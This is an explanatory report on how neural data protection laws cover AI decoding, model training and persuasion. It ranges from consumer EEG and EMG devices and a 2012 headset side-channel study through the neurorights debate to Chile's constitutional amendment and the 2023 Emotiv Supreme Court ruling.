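# Neural data protection laws and their reach over AI training and profiling

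## Neural data, AI decoding and privacy law: the basics

Neural data is information produced by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. For most of the past century only hospitals and laboratories collected it, under medical and research rules. Companies now collect it too, through headbands, earbuds and wristbands that track sleep, train concentration or control other devices. Since 2021 governments have responded by adding brain and nerve signals to their laws. Chile amended its constitution, several US states amended their privacy statutes, the European Union addressed some of the same issues in its data protection and AI rules, and UNESCO adopted a non-binding Recommendation.

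Neurotechnology means devices that record or alter nervous system activity. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Neurotech consumer market atlas*, consumer firms make up 60 percent of the world's neurotechnology companies and have outnumbered medical ones since 2018. *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), from the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, dates the arrival of these devices at commercial scale to 2026. Much of the legal difficulty comes from the software, because a raw brain recording means little to a lay reader until an AI model turns it into a statement about the person recorded.

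### What the devices measure

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, which handle thought, emotion and the coordination of movement. The peripheral nervous system is the network of nerves that connects them to the rest of the body, carrying commands to the muscles and organs and bringing sensation back. Some of these signals are deliberate, and others, such as those that control heart rate, are involuntary. Victory (2025) argues in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, that the nervous system is involved in almost everything the body does, so a law that defines neural data loosely could cover the movement of a computer mouse.

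Four recording methods account for most of the devices at issue:

- **Electroencephalography (EEG)** picks up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is cheap and wearable, but the signal has to pass through bone, skin and hair, and blinks, muscle movements and the heartbeat add noise. Many consumer devices also record more coarsely than clinical ones, according to the UK data protection regulator, the ICO.
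- **Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI)** tracks blood flow, which rises in active regions of the brain. It is more accurate than EEG but has needed a large and expensive scanner, so it has mostly stayed in laboratories.
- **Implants** are electrodes that surgeons place on or in the brain. Researchers have used them to turn the attempted speech of paralysed patients into text. Because they require surgery, medical regulation already applies to them.
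- **Electromyography (EMG)** records the electrical activity of muscles, for instance at the wrist. Nerve cells in the spinal cord trigger the muscle fibres, so the muscle signal follows the nerve command closely. A law scholar and a neurobiologist, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, in *Mental privacy*, argue that EMG should count as neural data for this reason.

Today's consumer neurotechnology typically estimates attention, emotional arousal, fatigue, mental workload, and the brain's response to a stimulus such as an advertisement, but it does not read thoughts. *Mind Your Mind* (Lyreskog, Chneiweiss and colleagues, 2026), a guide for the European research infrastructure EBRAINS, describes these estimates.

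### How a decoder works

A decoder is a trained model that uses recorded nervous system activity to estimate something else, such as a word, an image, a hand movement or a level of attention. Meta's EMG wristband is a good example because *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes each step of its development.

To collect labeled muscle signals, the Meta team had volunteers sit at a laptop wearing a wristband and follow on-screen prompts to make nine different gestures in random order. A computer stored the muscle signal with the time of each prompt. Because people react at different speeds, an algorithm then moved each gesture label to the moment when the gesture most likely happened. This produced a large set of signal segments, each paired with a gesture.

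Training came next. A neural network takes in a stretch of signal and guesses its label. The training procedure compares the guess with the actual label and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The trained model runs without the recordings, which influence its output only through the parameters.

The third step is to apply the model to new signals, which is difficult because the same gesture produces different signals in different people, and even in one person after she takes the band off and puts it back on. In a test with 100 participants, a model trained on the participant's own signals beat every model trained on another person's in 98 cases. The team then trained models on pooled recordings from between 162 and 6,627 people, depending on the task, and these models worked for new users without calibration. Error fell as the number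 of contributors rose, which probably partly explains why device makers want to keep their customers' recordings.

The final output is typically a probability for each label, such as 0.8 for a finger pinch and 0.1 for a thumb tap. Software then applies a threshold and acts on the result.

Moods and attention are harder to decode than gestures, partly because they are harder to label. Developers can observe whether a person pinched her fingers, but they cannot directly check whether she was focused. They use a stand-in, such as whether she was doing arithmetic or resting, and the model learns to detect that instead. A single accuracy figure can also be misleading. If a decoder catches 80 percent of a worker's distracted minutes and wrongly flags 20 percent of her attentive ones, then in an hour with ten distracted minutes it correctly flags eight minutes and wrongly flags ten, so more than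 half of its warnings are false. *TechDispatch on Neurodata* (2024), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), raises the legal issue of accuracy. European law requires personal data to be accurate, and the EDPS counts inferences drawn directly from brain signals as neural data in their own right.

### One user, three products

Dana, an imaginary accountant, uses three products. She bought the first herself, an EEG headband for focus training. Electrodes on her forehead record voltage, and an app turns it into a focus score that changes as she works. Neurable, a real company in this business, may hold focus data for each session, insights such as the user's best time of day, and any health condition the user chooses to disclose, such as ADHD, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2024). It collects raw EEG only from users who opt in.

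Her second product is a wristband that controls her smart glasses. It records muscle signals and wrist motion and uses them to infer gestures, so a pinch starts the music and finger movements become text. Meta's *Wrist Input Privacy Notice* (2026) covers a real device of this kind. When a wearer reports a bug, the recordings she shares go to Meta's servers and are linked to her account, and Meta may use them to improve and develop its products.

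Her employer chose the third, meeting software that analyses her voice, her face and the text she types to infer whether she is engaged, bored or irritated. It has no sensor on her body. Lyreskog and colleagues, following UNESCO, use the term "indirect neural data" for data such as facial expressions and heart rate when used to infer a mental state. Under most statutes, such data would count as non-neural. The meeting software is used to infer quite personal things about Dana's mind without measuring any nerve activity, while the wristband picks up her nerve commands but reveals almost nothing about her mind.

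A law can take hold of each product at four points.

| | Headband | Wristband | Meeting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | Scalp voltage | Muscle voltage, wrist motion | Voice, face, text |
| Inference | Focus score | Gestures, handwriting | Mood, engagement |
| Trained model | Focus decoder | Gesture and handwriting decoders | Emotion classifier |
| Possible use | Training feedback, or the timing of an advertisement | Control of the glasses | Meeting summaries, or a performance review |

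In practice, a rule can cover one of these four and miss the others. The EDPS describes a fictitious but representative school whose pupils wear attention headsets. The raw signals stay on a server at the school, teachers watch live scores for each child, and the results go into long-term storage both locally and in the cloud. A rule about raw signals alone would not cover the scores. Likewise, if Dana made her headband company delete her recordings and scores, any decoder the company had already trained on them would keep working as before. The uses that matter most here are persuasion and profiling, which means automated processing to evaluate or predict something about a person.

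### How privacy statutes work

Most privacy statutes apply to personal data, meaning information linked or reasonably linkable to an identifiable person. Companies and regulators disagree about whether brain signals qualify. An undated version of EMOTIV's *Privacy Policy* classes EEG data from its headsets as not personal, on the ground that the data alone cannot identify the user, and treats information derived from them, such as performance metrics, the same way. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considers brain signals personal data even when no name is attached, because they differ enough between people to single someone out. The laboratory evidence favours the EDPS. *Privacy and the Connected Mind* (Greenberg, Ringrose and colleagues, 2021) reports identification from less than 30 seconds of recording, but adds that this is likely to be difficult outside the laboratory.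 The classification matters because privacy statutes generally do not cover data that are not personal. Neurable, for example, reserves the right to remove identifying details from users' information and to use and share the result for its own business purposes.

Most privacy statutes set stricter rules for sensitive personal data, such as health and biometric data. US states have mostly protected neural data by adding it to this category. EU law has a similar list of "special categories" of data, which companies may not process unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considers that neural data often falls into these categories.

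The resulting protection usually depends on consent. Under an opt-in rule, a company must get a person's consent before using their data, while under an opt-out rule it may use the data until the person objects. Most of the states compared by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, require opt-in consent for sensitive health data, with California the main exception. Opt-out rules put the burden on the user. An EMOTIV customer covered by one, for example, has to ask the company to stop selling or sharing her data, and the company then has up to 15 business days to respond.

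Either kind of consent suits brain signals poorly. Dana can decide what to type into a form, but she can't control the voltage at her scalp in the same way. In an example from Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, the owner of a meditation headset agrees to data collection in the morning, and that agreement also covers logging small signs of anxiety later in the day. Users often have little information when they agree. The Neurorights Foundation, a US non-profit, examined 30 consumer companies in 2024. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, 29 appeared to have access to customers' neural data without meaningful limits, and 60 percent gave no information about neural data specifically.

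Purpose limitation is meant to fill gaps left by consent. It bars a company that collects data for one purpose from freely using them for another. How much the rule restricts a company depends on how broadly the company words the original purpose. Neurable promises to ask for fresh consent before any incompatible new use, but its original purposes already include developing new products, which could arguably cover training a new decoder. Lyreskog and colleagues advise buyers to watch for phrases such as "for algorithm training" that come without a separate opt-in.

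Enforcement varies as much as the rules. In the EU, national data protection authorities can investigate and fine, and individuals can claim compensation in court. In the US, state attorneys general usually enforce the law, and California also has a specialised privacy agency. A few statutes, including Washington's My Health My Data Act, let individuals sue. Many companies and people fall outside these laws. Neurable wrote in 2024 that it was still too small to be covered by the states' general privacy statutes. California's law protects employees but Colorado's does not (Arnold & Porter, 2025), so Dana's rights over the meeting software depend on which state she works in.

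### Why US health privacy law misses most of these devices

Whether the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects a brain recording depends on who holds it. The law binds health plans, health care providers that bill electronically, the clearinghouses that process their records, and the contractors ("business associates") that handle health information for them. The US health department, HHS, says no one else has to comply. HIPAA therefore covers an EEG recording in a neurologist's file but usually not a similar one on a headband company's server. HHS also has no authority under HIPAA over employers or life insurers, which have an obvious interest in people's attention or mental health.

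Device makers often describe their products as wellness tools. BrainBit's *Privacy Policy for Mind Tracker BCI* (2026), for instance, covers an app that the company presents as a wellness application, not a medical device. That label matters mainly for medical device regulation. Even a certified medical device would fall outside HIPAA if its maker sold it directly to the public with no clinic or insurer involved. The government has known about this gap since at least 2016, when the federal office for health information technology (ONC) addressed it in a report to Congress, *Examining Oversight of the Privacy & Security of Health Data*.

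The main remaining federal protection is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. It gives Dana no right to see or delete her data and does not require a company to publish a privacy policy. It works best against a company that has broken a promise.

### Three questions for every law

The first question is whether the law covers what an AI system infers about a person's mind. Dana's meeting software is the hard case. Victory argues that an emotional state inferred from heart rate, breathing and speech is functionally the same as one inferred directly from the nervous system, and may reveal more. A statute that protects only nervous system measurements does not cover the meeting software.

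The second question is whether a law covers the use of neural data to train models. With the wristband, a single bug report can put Dana's muscle recordings into the development of Meta's next product. A law might require separate consent for training or treat it as part of improving the service. It may or may not address the model that remains after she deletes her recordings.

The third question is whether it covers the use of neural data, or of inferences about Dana's mind, to persuade her. Lyreskog and colleagues warn of devices that time advertisements for when the wearer is most tired or suggestible. Dana's headband company would know when she is in that state. Neurable promises not to use focus or brainwave data to personalise its marketing, and the Federal Trade Commission could enforce that promise under Section 5. A competitor that never made such a promise would face less risk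 of enforcement.

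## 2012 to 2020: the first headset attacks and the call for neurorights

In 2012 Martinovic, Davies and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tested whether an app on a cheap gaming headset could pick up facts its user had not chosen to share. They described it as the first security study of consumer brain devices. The headset was Emotiv's EPOC. Emotiv ran an app store for outside developers, who had unrestricted access to the raw EEG and could display anything on the user's screen. An attacker therefore needed no more access than an ordinary app had.

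The attack relied on the P300, a rise in voltage roughly 300 milliseconds after a person sees something that stands out as relevant to her. It appears when she spots an item she is looking for in a stream of others, and also when an item means something to her, such as her own name in a list of random names. An attacker can flash a series of options and look for the one that draws the strongest response.

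The team recruited 30 computer science students and tested 28, after low headset batteries ruled out two. During calibration, the screen flashed the digits 0 to 9 in random order, 16 times each, while the student counted one chosen digit and a classifier learned to recognize the student's response to that digit. Each student then did six tasks of about 90 seconds, which concerned the first digit of a PIN, the student's bank (once with photos of cash machines and once with debit cards), their month of birth, a face they knew and the area where they lived.

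The software was most accurate at guessing month of birth, where its first guess was right for almost 60 percent of students, compared with about 8 percent by chance. It found the home area for about 30 percent, though in this task students were told to count how often their own area lit up. Its first guess at the PIN digit was right for about 20 percent, compared with 10 percent by chance. In a group of 28, that is about six students instead of three.

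The team also measured the leak as a reduction in entropy, the uncertainty that remains about an answer. For K equally likely options, the entropy is log₂ K bits, or about 3.6 bits for twelve months. If H is the entropy left after the attack, the leak is 1 − H / log₂ K, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attack that is always right. The best classifier reached 43 percent for month of birth, roughly as if it had narrowed twelve months to four. For most other tasks the leak was between 10 and 20 percent, which would narrow ten options to between six and eight.

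The conditions favoured the attack. The students knew that the experiment concerned privacy, sat still, and used a PIN they had made up for it. The attack was not hidden inside a game, and nobody tried to resist it. An early version with bank logos failed because participants recognised all the banks. The method detects which of the attacker's options a person recognises, so it cannot reveal a fact that the attacker has not listed. Lange, Massart and colleagues (2018) later returned to the PIN task in *Side-channel attacks against the human brain* and confirmed that an attacker could recover part of the code with a high probability of success.

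In one variant, the software collected labelled training data without the student's deliberate help. It showed her pictures of ten strangers and Barack Obama, and labelled her brain signals on the assumption that she knew only Obama. The classifier trained this way performed worse than the one trained by having her count digits, but better than guessing.

### The proposals of 2017

Five years later the discussion had moved from security to human rights. Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, argued that existing rights might not be enough. Their main reason was the weak control that people have over their own brain signals, which also makes consent a poor safeguard. Ienca and Andorno also pointed out that a brain recording is hard to separate from its source, the person's neural activity, so they wanted protection to begin before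 she expresses anything. Their precedent was genetics, where a 1997 UNESCO declaration had recognised a new right not to know one's own genetic information. They proposed four rights:

- **Cognitive liberty.** Earlier writers had used this term both for the freedom to use neurotechnology and for the freedom to refuse it. Ienca and Andorno took up only the refusal. The right would forbid a government or an employer from forcing someone to wear a device.
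- **Mental privacy.** This would forbid others from collecting, storing or using brain information from a device without authorisation, including signals of which the person is unaware. They did not think it absolute. A court might order a scan of a suspect in a serious crime, although the rule against forced self-incrimination left them undecided.
- **Mental integrity.** This would forbid unauthorised manipulation of a person's neural signals that harms her. One example is a criminal who overrides the signals with which a disabled user steers a wheelchair.
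- **Psychological continuity.** This would forbid changing someone's personality, preferences or habits of thought without consent, and it requires no proof of harm. Ienca and Andorno applied it to advertising as well. A marketing company, NeuroFocus, had tested stimuli shorter than 30 milliseconds, too brief for viewers to notice.

In November of the same year, Yuste and Goering (2017) and 23 others set out a broader programme in *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, published in *Nature*. They wrote it after a workshop at Columbia University that included people from Google and the neurotechnology company Kernel. Their four priorities were privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation (the use of devices to extend mental or physical abilities), and bias. On privacy, they wanted companies not to share neural data by default, and to ask for consent that specifies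 who will use the data, for what purposes and for how long. They also wanted strict limits on sales of the data, perhaps modelled on the US law that bans trade in organs. Because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is not legally binding, they also called for an international convention.

Yuste's NeuroRights Initiative at Columbia later restated these priorities as five rights, which *Novel Neurorights* (Bublitz, 2022) quotes from the Initiative's website. A right to personal identity would prohibit technology from disrupting the sense of self. A right to free will would forbid "unknown manipulation from external neurotechnologies". A right to mental privacy would keep data from measuring neural activity private and strictly regulate their sale and use. A right to equal access to mental augmentation would forbid reserving enhancements for a few, and a right to protection from algorithmic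 bias would require developers to counter bias in machine learning. The Initiative lobbied for these rights, and Chile took up the idea in its constitution in 2021.

### Are new rights necessary?

Bublitz, a legal scholar in Hamburg, thought the lobbying for neurorights should stop. He argued that human rights are deliberately abstract so that they cover cases their drafters never imagined. The fact that the Universal Declaration of 1948 predates neurotechnology is therefore weak evidence that new rights are needed. A general right to privacy already implies privacy of the mind, and an 1890 article that helped to found that right mentioned a person's "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions". If European data protection law leaves some neural data out of its list of sensitive categories, legislators can add a word to the list. Freedom of thought is also a strong candidate for protecting the mind,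 since the UN Human Rights Committee accepts no limits on it.

Bublitz also worries about rights inflation, in which each addition to the list of human rights weakens the rest. In 1984 the legal scholar Philip Alston proposed that any new human right should protect a fundamental value, add something to existing law, be capable of wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. Bublitz finds that all five of the Initiative's rights fail these tests. Philosophers have disputed the concept of free will for centuries, and he thinks mental privacy repeats what the law already contains. New rights also have drawbacks. For example, a strict rule on neural data could obstruct medical research.

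Ienca and Andorno had anticipated the inflation worry and believed that their four rights met the tests. Ienca conceded more in *On Neurorights* (2021), where he suggested treating neurorights by default as new readings of existing rights and recognising one as new only if it passes tests like Alston's. He still thought that someone had to spell out their content, because the scope of freedom of thought remains largely unexplored. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since both want lawyers to develop existing rights and they differ over how much of the result needs a new name.

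Implants probably give defenders of neurorights their best case. *Consent in flux*, an article on brain-computer interfaces and informed consent, cites an argument by Cassinadri and Ienca that removing an implant against a patient's will violates her mental integrity and psychological continuity. A right to privacy would do little for her, because her complaint would not be about information. But the older right to physical and mental integrity, already in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, might protect her.

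Bublitz seems mostly correct about the Initiative's five rights. He could not easily identify a legal case whose outcome they would change, and their published descriptions do not include one. But his alternative also has a weakness, because an abstract right helps Dana against a headband company only once a court or legislature has applied it to such companies. Susser and Cabrera note in *Brain Data in Context* (2023) that states bear the main responsibility for upholding human rights and often report on their own compliance. This problem affects old and new rights alike, and it is a reason to look to ordinary statutes.

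### Is brain data special?

Critics use the term neuro-exceptionalism for the view that information about the brain differs in kind from other personal information and needs its own rules. Defenders of this view usually argue that brain information reveals more about a person, that people have less control over it, and that nobody can be sure what future analysis will extract from it.

Susser and Cabrera answer that all three apply to data that companies already collect. Advertisers claim that browsing behaviour exposes hidden preferences. Leaked documents indicated that Facebook could infer from teenagers' activity when they felt anxious or overwhelmed. Much online behaviour is habitual, so people do not consciously control what it reveals, and it is harder to stop than wearing a headset. As with brain data, it is uncertain what genetic data may later reveal. A brain signal reveals little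 about the mind until someone links it to other measurements. Susser and Cabrera conclude that neurotechnology raises serious privacy concerns, but that for now other tracking raises the same ones. They fear that separate campaigns for brain rights could weaken the effort to pass stronger general privacy law.

In reply, Ienca and Andorno accept that interrogation and the polygraph threatened mental privacy long before brain scanners. They argue that neurotechnology gives much greater access to the mind than those methods, which work through proxies such as speech and pulse and are often too inaccurate to justify conclusions about what a person thinks.

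The 2012 experiment gives this reply only limited support. It showed a leak that users could not easily control, whereas they have somewhat more control over what they type or post. But the leak gave only weak clues to facts such as a birth month or a bank, which many companies already know. The balance may shift as decoders improve, so the claim that brain data are no different from other data seems safest with the "for now" that Susser and Cabrera attach to it.

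Another way to resolve the dispute is to protect mental information whatever its source. Ienca moved in this direction in 2021 by distinguishing neuroprivacy, which covers neural data, from mental privacy, which covers information about the mind "however collected or inferred". Under that definition, the right to mental privacy covers Dana's meeting software. The drawback is that the definition is broad, since a great deal of ordinary data reveals something about a person's mood.

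### Consent and ownership

Yuste and Goering's proposals combine individual control over neural data with rules like those for organs. Data would be transferred only with the person's consent, and some transactions would be prohibited even when the seller is willing.

Bublitz calls the analogy absurd because someone who sells a kidney no longer has it, while data can be copied without loss. He sees no reason why a company should not buy recordings from the motor cortex, the area that controls movement, to improve its gaming software. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it leaves out one reason for limiting sales. Yuste and Goering feared that neural data from many willing sharers, combined with other data, would allow "good enough" conclusions about people who refuse to share. The sharers' consent cannot solve that problem, because the conclusions affect other people. A limit on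 sales would at least address it, though a rule on what companies may infer would do so more directly.

Susser and Cabrera object to the control model itself. They prefer the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which a flow of information is judged by the norms of the setting in which it occurs. If a new technology changes the sender, recipient, subject, type of information or terms of transmission, the test is whether the change undermines the purpose of the setting. A patient intake app that sends medical details to outside companies is suspect because patients who lose trust in their doctors tell them less. In the headband example, it would be acceptable for Dana to receive her focus score but objectionable for her employer to receive it, even if she had consented.

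The theory has limits, and Susser and Cabrera acknowledge some of them. It cannot settle disagreements about what is appropriate, and brain data has no established norms yet. Someone still has to decide which uses are harmful. In 2026 this line of thought returned in arguments for regulating how data is used instead of regulating particular types of data.

### What the rights implied for inference, training and persuasion

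None of these proposals was drafted as a statute, so the table gives a reading of what each right would plausibly have required.

| Right | Inference | Training | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ienca and Andorno* | | | |
| Cognitive liberty | No inference from forced recording | No forced contribution of recordings | No forced brain stimulation |
| Mental privacy | Covers brain information from a device; mood inferred from other data only in Ienca's 2021 version | Authorisation needed to use recordings | Limits the data available, not the message |
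| Mental integrity | Little | Little | Only direct, harmful manipulation of neural signals |
| Psychological continuity | Little | Little | Covers hidden influence on preferences |
| *NeuroRights Initiative* | | | |
| Personal identity | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly, if it disrupts the sense of self |
| Free will | Little | Little | Covers hidden manipulation by neurotechnology |
| Mental privacy | Covers measured neural data; unclear on conclusions drawn from them | Strict regulation of use | Limits the data available, not the message |
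| Equal access to augmentation | None | None | None |
| Protection from bias | Fairer results across groups | Checks on bias, not consent | None |

Training received the least attention. Yuste and Goering did recommend federated learning, in which each user's device trains the model locally and sends back only the resulting updates, so the recordings never leave the device. This would keep the muscle signals from Dana's wristband off Meta's servers. But Meta could still apply the trained model to strangers, which is how the "good enough" conclusions that worried Yuste and Goering would arise.

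Of the proposed rights, psychological continuity gave the broadest protection against persuasion, because it required neither a device on the body nor proof of harm. The Initiative's right to free will was narrower because it concerned manipulation by neurotechnologies. It might not cover an advertisement on Dana's phone timed to a low focus score, if the phone does not count as a neurotechnology. Bublitz thought a right against manipulation was worth considering, but only with a theory of which influences are impermissible. Ienca agreed that the concept still lacked a clear definition.

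## 2021 to 2023: Chile's constitutional amendment and the Emotiv ruling

In October 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. *Ley Núm. 21.383* (Diario Oficial, 2021) added one paragraph to Article 19, the constitution's list of rights. Guido Girardi, then a senator, proposed the amendment with four colleagues.

The amendment requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect life and physical and psychological integrity. It also requires Congress to regulate the use of science and technology on people, with special protection for brain activity "as well as the information coming from it". Congress added this text to number 1 of Article 19, which covers life and integrity, although number 4 already protects private life.

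The amendment does not name any of the five rights that the NeuroRights Initiative had promoted. It also does not define brain information, set consent rules or impose penalties, leaving all of that to ordinary legislation. Courts can still apply it, because Chileans may ask an appeals court directly to protect a constitutional right through a procedure called the *recurso de protección*, or protection action.

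### The companion bill

Congress was supposed to supply the details in a second bill, on neurorights and mental integrity, which the senators introduced alongside the amendment. According to Reche Tello (2021), in *Nuevos derechos frente a la neurotecnología*, the bill contained definitions, prohibitions, limits on what a person may consent to, and duties for the state. As introduced, it also applied Chile's organ donation law to collecting and handling neural data, which would have turned the comparison Yuste and Goering drew in 2017 into a legal rule. The limits on consent were probably its most important feature, since the amendment does not address uses that a customer has agreed to.

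The Senate approved a version of the bill, but it stalled in the Chamber of Deputies and has apparently gone no further. When the first major case under the amendment reached the Supreme Court in 2023, the judges had no neurotechnology statute to apply, so they relied on older laws on research, data protection and imports.

### Girardi's headset

Girardi brought the case himself. He had ordered an Insight, a wireless EEG headband much like Dana's, from Emotiv's website, and it arrived in March 2022. Martinovic and colleagues had tested attacks on the San Francisco company's gaming headset ten years earlier. According to Girardi's complaint, the Insight yields data on the wearer's gestures, movements, preferences, reaction times and cognitive activity.

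To use the Emotiv device, Girardi created an account in the company's cloud and accepted its terms. He then installed Emotiv Launcher, the program that manages the device, and had to accept terms again. Emotiv stored the recordings of his brain activity in its cloud, but he could not export them because he had chosen the free licence and only the paid one allowed exports.

His complaint listed risks including re-identification, hacking, sale of the data, surveillance and reuse without permission. He also alleged that Emotiv had breached Law 19.628, Chile's 1999 data protection law, by failing to take proper care of the data and by keeping brain information for "scientific and historical" research even after a user closed her account. He argued that keeping the information defeated the right to have data deleted.

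Emotiv answered that Girardi was misusing the procedure. It said he had given his express consent when asked, and that the risks he described were hypothetical and common to any online service that handles personal data. It also said he could have withdrawn his consent at any time but never did, and that he did not reply to the company's emails about it.

For users' personal data, Emotiv relied on pseudonymisation, which means storing the identifying details separately, so that someone who holds both parts can still reconnect them. It said that it had completely anonymised its research data, encrypted them and kept them apart from personal data. Law 19.628 treats data that nobody can link to an identifiable person as statistical data. Emotiv argued that the law did not cover such data, so Girardi had no right to have them deleted and the company could use them as it wished.

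The Santiago Court of Appeals asked the authorities about the Insight headset. The Public Health Institute, which regulates medical products, and the Ministry of Health both replied that it needed no authorisation. The customs service reported that the device required a particular import certificate and that it had found none. The court rejected Girardi's action in May 2023.

### What the Supreme Court decided

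On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Ángela Vivanco wrote the judgment, which replaced 19 of the lower court's numbered grounds with the Supreme Court's own.

The judges began with the 2021 amendment, which they called a direct mandate of protection, and cited several international texts, including UNESCO's declaration on bioethics. On Emotiv's research data, though, they turned to Article 11 of Law 20.120, a 2006 statute on scientific research on humans. It requires prior, express, free and informed consent. Participants must know the study's purpose, benefits and risks, and may withdraw without penalty. They must sign a record of their consent, and the researchers must ask for consent again if the terms change in more than minor ways.

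Emotiv had argued that anonymisation turned users' recordings into statistics that anyone could use. The judges thought the first question was whether the user had agreed to the research. They reasoned that scientific research is different from keeping statistics and that Chilean law regulates it separately. A company that collects information for one purpose may not use it for another unless the person knows and approves. The judges also refused to treat the agreements a customer accepts when buying a device as tacit consent. Emotiv needed specific consent that stated the purpose of the research.

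Because of this reasoning, the court did not have to decide whether Emotiv's anonymisation worked. It also did not settle whether neural data count as personal data, a question that *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* (2024) takes up. Under the court's approach, a company seems to need consent while a recording is still linked to a known user, and deleting the name later does not make up for missing consent, which counters one of the industry's most common defences.

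The other half of the judgment is weaker. The judges observed that the brain's electrical activity used to be wholly private and dealt with only in medical settings. They concluded that the competent authority must examine a device like the Insight before Chile allows its sale and use. They found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to integrity and privacy by selling the headset without all the relevant authorisations or an evaluation by the health authority. But the health authorities had already told the courts that the headset needed no authorisation, so the court was sending back a question they had already answered. The only missing document in the judgment's account of the facts was the customs certificate. *La deferencia judicial a las agencias expertas* (Bravo Alliende, 2024) discusses the ruling as a case about how far judges should defer to specialist agencies.

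The orders were narrower than much of the attention to the case might suggest. Girardi had asked the court to do the following:

- make Emotiv change its privacy policy on brain data for users in Chile;
- stop sales of the Insight in Chile until it did so;
- delete his brain information from Emotiv's database;
- take any other measures needed to restore his rights, and award costs.

The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data. It also ordered the Public Health Institute and the customs authority to evaluate the headset and take whatever steps were legally required to bring its sale, use and data handling into line with Chilean law. It did not order a new privacy policy or a halt to sales, the two requests that would have helped other customers directly. Court judgments in Chile bind only the parties, so another Insight user who wanted her recordings deleted would have to ask Emotiv or bring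 her own case.

### How far the reasoning reaches

The amendment and the ruling cover inferences from brain recordings fairly well. The amendment's phrase "information coming from" brain activity naturally describes a focus score. The ruling ordered Emotiv to delete all the information it had stored in connection with Girardi's use of the device, without singling out the raw EEG. If Dana won a similar case against her headband company, she could reasonably expect it to delete her scores along with the recordings.

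The ruling is harder to apply to AI training, and the court never mentioned models. It did state generally that information collected for one purpose cannot be used for another without the person's approval, which would apply to a company that collects EEG to give users a focus score and then trains a new decoder on it. But the requirement for specific consent came from Law 20.120, which covers scientific research, and Emotiv had described its own purpose as research. A company that called the same work "product improvement" could argue that the law did not apply. I would guess that this argument has some chance of success for routine engineering and less for a large study of how users' brains differ. Even if a user clearly won, the remedy might not extend to the decoder, because the court ordered the deletion of information stored in Emotiv's "cloud or portals", and removing a person's data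 from a trained model is a separate problem.

The wristband is a borderline case. A lawyer could call its muscle signals information from brain activity, because many of the nerve commands behind them begin in the brain. But the judges wrote about the brain's electrical activity and an aspect of the person that used to be private, whereas people often pinch their fingers in public.

Dana's meeting software almost certainly falls outside the amendment. Her voice, face and typing all come from brain activity in a loose sense, but a court that accepted this reading would have to treat nearly everything people do as protected brain information. Nothing in the judgment supports that reading. Dana would have to rely on the ordinary right to privacy and data protection law.

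The ruling also has little bearing on persuasion. Girardi complained about the commercial use of brain data, but the court found a breach on other grounds and did not discuss advertising or influence. The amendment's reference to psychological integrity might still support a case against manipulative advertising.

### Would ordinary privacy law have been enough?

The Chilean scholars Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák questioned the need for the amendment in *Acerca de la necesidad de proteger constitucionalmente la actividad e información cerebral* (2021), published the year Congress passed it. Another Chilean scholar, Pino Pino, critically examines the new paragraph in *Neuroderechos y dogmática constitucional* and sets out concerns from constitutional scholarship.

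The ruling supports doubts about the need for neurorights more than its reputation suggests, because a court could have ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's recordings without citing the 2021 amendment. The constitution had protected private life long before then, and Law 19.628 already restricted companies to the purposes for which they had collected data and gave people a right to deletion. The rule on research consent came from a 2006 statute, and the customs certificate was unrelated to neurorights.

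The Court of Appeals' rejection of Girardi's claim does not prove much about whether ordinary law could have produced the Supreme Court's ruling. The amendment was already in force when he sued, so both courts had the same constitution and statutes to apply, and they still disagreed.

A better reply concerns the review before sale. No statute that the court cited required the health authority to examine a wellness headset, as the agencies had pointed out. The judges derived this duty mainly from the idea that the state owes special care to brain activity, which the amendment added. The amendment may also have made them more willing to apply a research statute to a consumer device, though the judges did not say so. I think the critics are right about consent and deletion, but that the amendment did make a difference to the demand for prior review. It is unclear whether that difference is welcome,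 because neither the court nor Congress has given the agencies criteria for the review.

### The new data protection law

Congress has meanwhile overhauled Chile's general privacy law, Law 19.628, through *Ley Núm. 21.719* (Diario Oficial, 2024). The new law creates a data protection agency, which Chile has lacked. It also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Chile or monitor their behaviour, so a company like Emotiv could not avoid it by being based in San Francisco.

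The law was due to take effect in December 2026, but Congress voted in November to delay it until 15 October 2027. A Senate committee had approved a bill in October to postpone it by a year without changing the substantive duties, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). One reason for the delay is that the new agency does not yet exist in practice, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reported that by 19 November the bill needed only the final formalities to become law.

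The new definition of sensitive data does not name neural data, even though Congress wrote it three years after the amendment. The list includes health data, biometric data and data on a person's "human biological profile". Brain recordings could enter through any of these, with quite different consequences:

- **Biometric data** must permit or confirm a person's unique identification. An EEG recording would qualify if a company used it to recognise the wearer, but Dana's headband does not do that.
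- **Health data** would include a recording that a company used to detect epilepsy or depression. A focus score is less clear.
- **Biological profile** data are data "such as" genetic, proteomic or metabolic data. The wording leaves room for brain signals, but the three examples all come from the body's chemistry.

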